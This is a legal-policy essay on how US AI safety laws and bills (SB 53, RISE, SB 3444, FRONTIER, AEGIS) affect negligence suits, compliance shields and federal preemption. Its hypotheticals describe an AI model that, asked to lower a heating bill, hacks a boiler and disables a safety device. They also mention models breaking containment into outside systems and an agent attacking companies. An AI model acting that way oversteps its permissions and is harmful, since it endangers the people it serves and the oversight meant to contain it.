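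Identifying the interest a law protects, such as privacy, does not help a victim prove what happened or collect from a bankrupt company. It also does not determine whether the law should act before or after an injury. Privacy can justify both the EU's ban on nudification apps and a suit for damages by a woman whose photograph somebody altered. To choose between a ban and a suit, legislators have to ask whether the injury can be undone, whether the victim could find and sue the person responsible, and what people would lose if the product disappeared.

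## How safety statutes and lawsuits affect each other

Safety statutes and lawsuits can apply to the same event. Suppose a developer publishes the framework that California's SB 53 requires. In it, the developer promises to test whether each new model hacks into systems without permission, and not to release any model that does. The developer then skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. A homeowner asks that model to cut her heating bill. The model hacks into her boiler's controls and switches off a safety device, and carbon monoxide makes her seriously ill.

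### The safety plan as evidence

The homeowner can sue for negligence and show the jury the framework. A broken promise does not by itself prove that the developer breached its duty of care, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. But the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to run the test, because it had told the public it would.

Earlier test results could help the homeowner if the previous model had broken into other devices during testing, because they would show that the company knew of the danger. If that model had passed every time, the company could say that it had little reason to worry. In both cases, the homeowner still has to show that the skipped test would probably have revealed the problem and led the company to hold the model back.

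Incident reports can also show what a developer knew. The public-records exemption in the California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* covers only requests to the state, so a court could still order the developer to hand over its own copy of a report.

Congress chose a different rule for railroads. People suing over a train accident cannot use the railroad's report to the government about it, though they can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI would give developers less reason to file vague reports. But it would hurt plaintiffs more than the railroad rule does, because a train wreck leaves physical evidence, while the developer's records may be the only evidence of what a model did.

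If the company strengthens its framework after the injury, California law bars the homeowner from using the change to prove negligence. The state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability, so she has a reason to bring both claims.

### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that a man was driving at night without the lights New York law required. New York's highest court held that breaking such a law without an excuse is negligence in itself, so a jury cannot decide that driving without lights was reasonable. Lawyers call this rule negligence per se.

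California has a slightly weaker version, in which a court presumes negligence if:

- the defendant broke a statute or regulation
- the breach caused the injury
- the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event
- the victim belonged to the group that the statute was meant to protect

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

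The homeowner meets the first condition, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. The third condition is her main obstacle. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to prevent disease. SB 53's framework duties are meant to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and only one person was hurt here. The homeowner can reply that SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person, but a judge may well side with the developer.

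If the model had done the same thing to a whole apartment block and seriously injured sixty people, the statute would fit the case much better. SB 53 is therefore most useful as proof of negligence after a catastrophe, while the victim of an isolated accident can use the framework only as ordinary evidence.

Victims cannot sue for a breach of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, gives them no such right either, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The homeowner can still sue for negligence, because the California and New York laws leave existing remedies in force. California's presumption is a rule of evidence within that ordinary claim, so she may be able to use it even though she cannot enforce SB 53 herself. A New York judge might refuse to treat every breach as negligence, because that would bring back the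 private suits that the legislature rejected.

### Why obeying a statute does not end a claim

If the developer ran the test and kept every other promise, most American courts would treat its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still find that the company should have done more. This is because legislatures usually set minimum standards and cannot foresee every danger.

Compliance with SB 53 is especially weak evidence of care because each developer writes its own framework. A developer that promises little and keeps its promise shows that it is honest more than that it is careful. Compliance would be stronger evidence if officials had tested the model themselves, as they would under the SAFE AI Act.

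Schwartzstein and Shleifer make the best economic case for giving compliance more legal effect in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013). They start from the premise that courts make mistakes. Suppose a diagnostic model would bring society $100 million in benefits, including $8 million in profit for its developer. Even with every reasonable precaution, the model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so releasing the model would leave society $80 million better off on average.

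An accurate court would not find this developer negligent. If courts wrongly find it negligent half the time, the developer expects to pay $10 million, which is more than its profit, so it abandons the model. It would release the model if meeting a sound safety standard protected it from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce what the company pays.

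The shield can leave society worse off if the standard omits a useful precaution. Suppose another developer would release its model anyway, and a new precaution costing $3 million would cut the chance of the same accident from 10% to 5%. Fear of a lawsuit could persuade the developer to pay for it. With a shield, the developer has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that the standard omits, and society loses $7 million.

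*Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) gives an economic defence of the usual arrangement, in which courts demand more care than regulators do. Earlier work by Shavell, and by Kolstad and colleagues, found that lawmakers can set a lower minimum when companies also fear lawsuits. A legislature that shields companies from lawsuits for meeting the minimum therefore has to raise it, because the statute alone must then make them take enough care. If companies are instead shielded for following a plan they wrote themselves, the lawsuits are removed and the minimum stays low.

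### Bills that offer legal protection for disclosure

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill to shield AI developers from lawsuits over ordinary errors. U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the product's training data, performance and risks, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

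That is a lot of disclosure, some of it beyond what SB 53 requires. Sen. Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

The protection is also broad, because the bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It would therefore apply to much of what negligence law now covers, but not to recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

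The developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new way the product fails. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, and a patient dies on March 20 because a doctor relied on the model. Unless the developer's silence was reckless, the family could probably sue only the doctor, who had no way to know about the flaw. A duty to warn users at once about dangerous failures would fix this while keeping the rest of the bargain.

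Users who take advice directly from a chatbot, as Bowen Wan did, would keep their claims, because no professional was involved. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would apply to conduct from December 1, 2025, so if Congress passed it unchanged now, it could cancel claims that people already have.

An Illinois proposal would shield developers from much larger claims. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026 with OpenAI's backing, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed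 the protocol before release. The bill defines critical harm similarly to New York's original RAISE Act, with the same threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Strangely, the threshold can reduce a developer's liability when more people die. If a careless developer's model helps a terrorist kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, their families can sue, and at $10 million a life the developer could owe $990 million. If the attack kills 100, a developer that met the bill's conditions owes nothing.

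The bill would also remove liability's remaining effect on the worst risks. In Ramakrishnan's example, the firm with $20 billion spent $50 million on safety because a disaster could have cost it everything. Under SB 3444, it would have no financial reason to spend more than it had promised in its own protocol. The protocol has to describe how the company will monitor a model after release, but the shield depends on following the protocol before release, so a company that later stopped monitoring might still be protected from lawsuits.

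Supporters can say that the shield gives developers a reason to publish a plan, though California already requires one without offering a shield. Anthropic (2026) opposes this kind of exchange in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that compliance with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

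The July text of the FRONTIER Act would protect auditors instead of developers. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed verification organisation had assessed, victims could sue the organisation only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, small testing firms might refuse the work, since none could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But developers choose their own auditors, and near-total immunity would remove one incentive for an auditor to assess a model thoroughly. A cap on damages would preserve some of that incentive.

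### What federal law would displace

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can list the state laws to be overridden, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or covers a subject that Congress meant to keep for itself. Congress can use a savings clause to specify which laws and claims survive.

The broadest recent proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* warned that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over injuries, deaths and fraud caused by AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI safety laws, made a similar complaint that September about the next expected bill. His *A New Section 230* (2025) compared that bill to the provision that shields online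 platforms.

Later drafts are narrower. Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the bill would have left consumer-protection and common-law claims in place. The table compares this draft with the other federal proposals.

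| Proposal | State rules it would displace | State laws and claims it would save |
|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act draft, June 2026** | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | General laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI |
| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for children |
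| **FRONTIER revision, November 2026** | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Rules that protect people more |
| **AEGIS draft, October 2026** | Rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability, according to Anthropic |
| **Blackburn draft, March 2026** | Rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and most rules on digital replicas of people | General laws, including common law |
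| **RISE Act, June 2025** | Claims over a shielded developer's errors in professional work | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation and claims outside professional use |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot law. A rule on how a company offers its chatbot to the public would probably have survived the Great American AI Act, but a rule requiring the company to change the model's training might not have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have done more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

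Trahan's November revision would use "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states can go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law with a shorter deadline and a narrower list of incidents is harder to rank against the federal one. Courts would need to compare such laws provision by provision.

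The White House's March 2026 framework would leave general laws in force but direct states not to penalise developers when other people misuse their models. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible result to the legal protection of gun manufacturers. Such protection could defeat a lawsuit by victims of a chemical attack, even if the developer had carelessly helped the attacker.

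### Whether the AEGIS threshold leaves liability intact

Anthropic's AEGIS draft would let a court block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended that threshold in a statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that it "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves the role of state common law.

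If the draft does what Cimino says, he is right about damages, because the threshold limits only the federal government's power to stop a model. The homeowner with the broken boiler could still sue for negligence, and the developer could not defend itself by arguing that fewer than 51 people were hurt.

His statement leaves out that lawsuits can also result in an order to stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the draft appears to bar states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. If Calvin is right, California could still seek penalties from OpenAI, but a state judge could not suspend a model before it caused a disaster. That would weaken state law against the disasters that damages deter least.

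A savings clause may not fully protect damages claims either. Alexis Geier was injured in 1992 when her Honda, which had no airbag, hit a tree. Under a savings clause in federal law, meeting federal safety standards did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against her in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and her claim would have taken away that choice. A developer could similarly argue that a federal law lets it choose its own safeguards. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court limited that argument to cases where preserving the choice was an important federal aim, so Congress should state clearly whether preserving developers' choice of safeguards is such an aim.

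Cimino mentions nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal law already overrides state law, but the Supreme Court reached opposite results on injured people's lawsuits in the two areas. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a $10 million punitive award over plutonium contamination. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's main claims against the manufacturer after the catheter burst. The device law overrode state "requirements", and the Court read that word to include duties that juries enforce.

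AEGIS would improve on state law in at least one respect. Cimino says it requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and SB 53 probably did not require such a report after the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason to adopt the reporting rule, but a federal minimum could include it and leave stricter state rules in place. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls AEGIS an early draft, and Cimino says Anthropic plans to revise the preemption language.

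### How a catastrophe law could leave smaller injuries without a remedy

The argument for dividing the work assumes that existing law will still cover smaller injuries. Suppose Congress passed a law that covered only catastrophes but also barred state claims "relating to the safety of frontier models". An AI agent could then do $5 million of damage to each of 100 companies in separate attacks, for a total of $500 million. Each attack would fall below the federal threshold, and the companies would have lost their state claims. The families of 500 people who died after separate conversations about medicine would be in the same position.

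Federal law has similarly limited lawsuits against health insurers. Juan Davila sued his insurer in Texas, alleging that it had refused to pay for the painkiller his doctor prescribed and that the cheaper drug he took instead had made him seriously ill. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on employee benefits displaced his claim. That law let him seek the benefit his plan owed him, but not damages for the illness.

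None of the 2026 bills in the table would go that far, because all of them preserve general law in some form. The more realistic danger is that a court could later read a vague word such as "requirement" or "regulates" to include jury verdicts. Congress could prevent that by stating that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection claims survive, and that compliance with the federal law is evidence of care but not a defence. Anthropic's June framework supports most of this, since it rejects both treating compliance as a legal shield and displacing common-law claims.

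### Several penalties for one event

If every law stays in force, a developer may face many penalties for the same conduct. In the apartment-block version of the boiler accident, sixty victims could sue. California could seek a fine under SB 53 and also sue under its Unfair Competition Law, whose penalties apply on top of those in other statutes. Other states might bring deception claims, because their residents could also read the broken promise on the company's website.

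The victims' suits do not duplicate one another, since each seeks payment for a different injury, and courts do not let a victim collect twice for the same loss. It is harder to judge whether penalties on top of damages are excessive, because that depends on how often victims can sue successfully. Suppose the victims' injuries come to $60 million and the developer pays all of it. If every such accident led to a successful suit, those damages would already give the developer the right incentive, and large fines on top could make it withdraw useful products. If victims could trace only one accident in four to its developer, the right total would be four times as large, or $240 million, so $180 million in penalties would not be excessive.

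Governments that sue a developer separately have no reason to aim for the right total penalty. FRONTIER's July text would partly coordinate these suits. Once the U.S. Attorney General sued a developer over a breach of the bill's audit rules, states could not file new suits over the same breach, and any they had already filed would pause. The paused suits could resume if the federal case ended without a ruling on the merits, so a weak federal suit dismissed early would not protect the developer from them. States could still sue over the same conduct under their own consumer laws. Congress could limit the total penalty in those cases by telling courts to take earlier penalties into account, without taking away any victim's claim.

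Overlapping penalties also matter when a developer runs short of money. In a liquidation, federal bankruptcy law generally ranks ordinary unsecured claims, including those of injured people, ahead of fines and punitive damages. That order protects victims only if the fines are still unpaid, and a start-up that has already paid several states may have little left when victims win their lawsuits.
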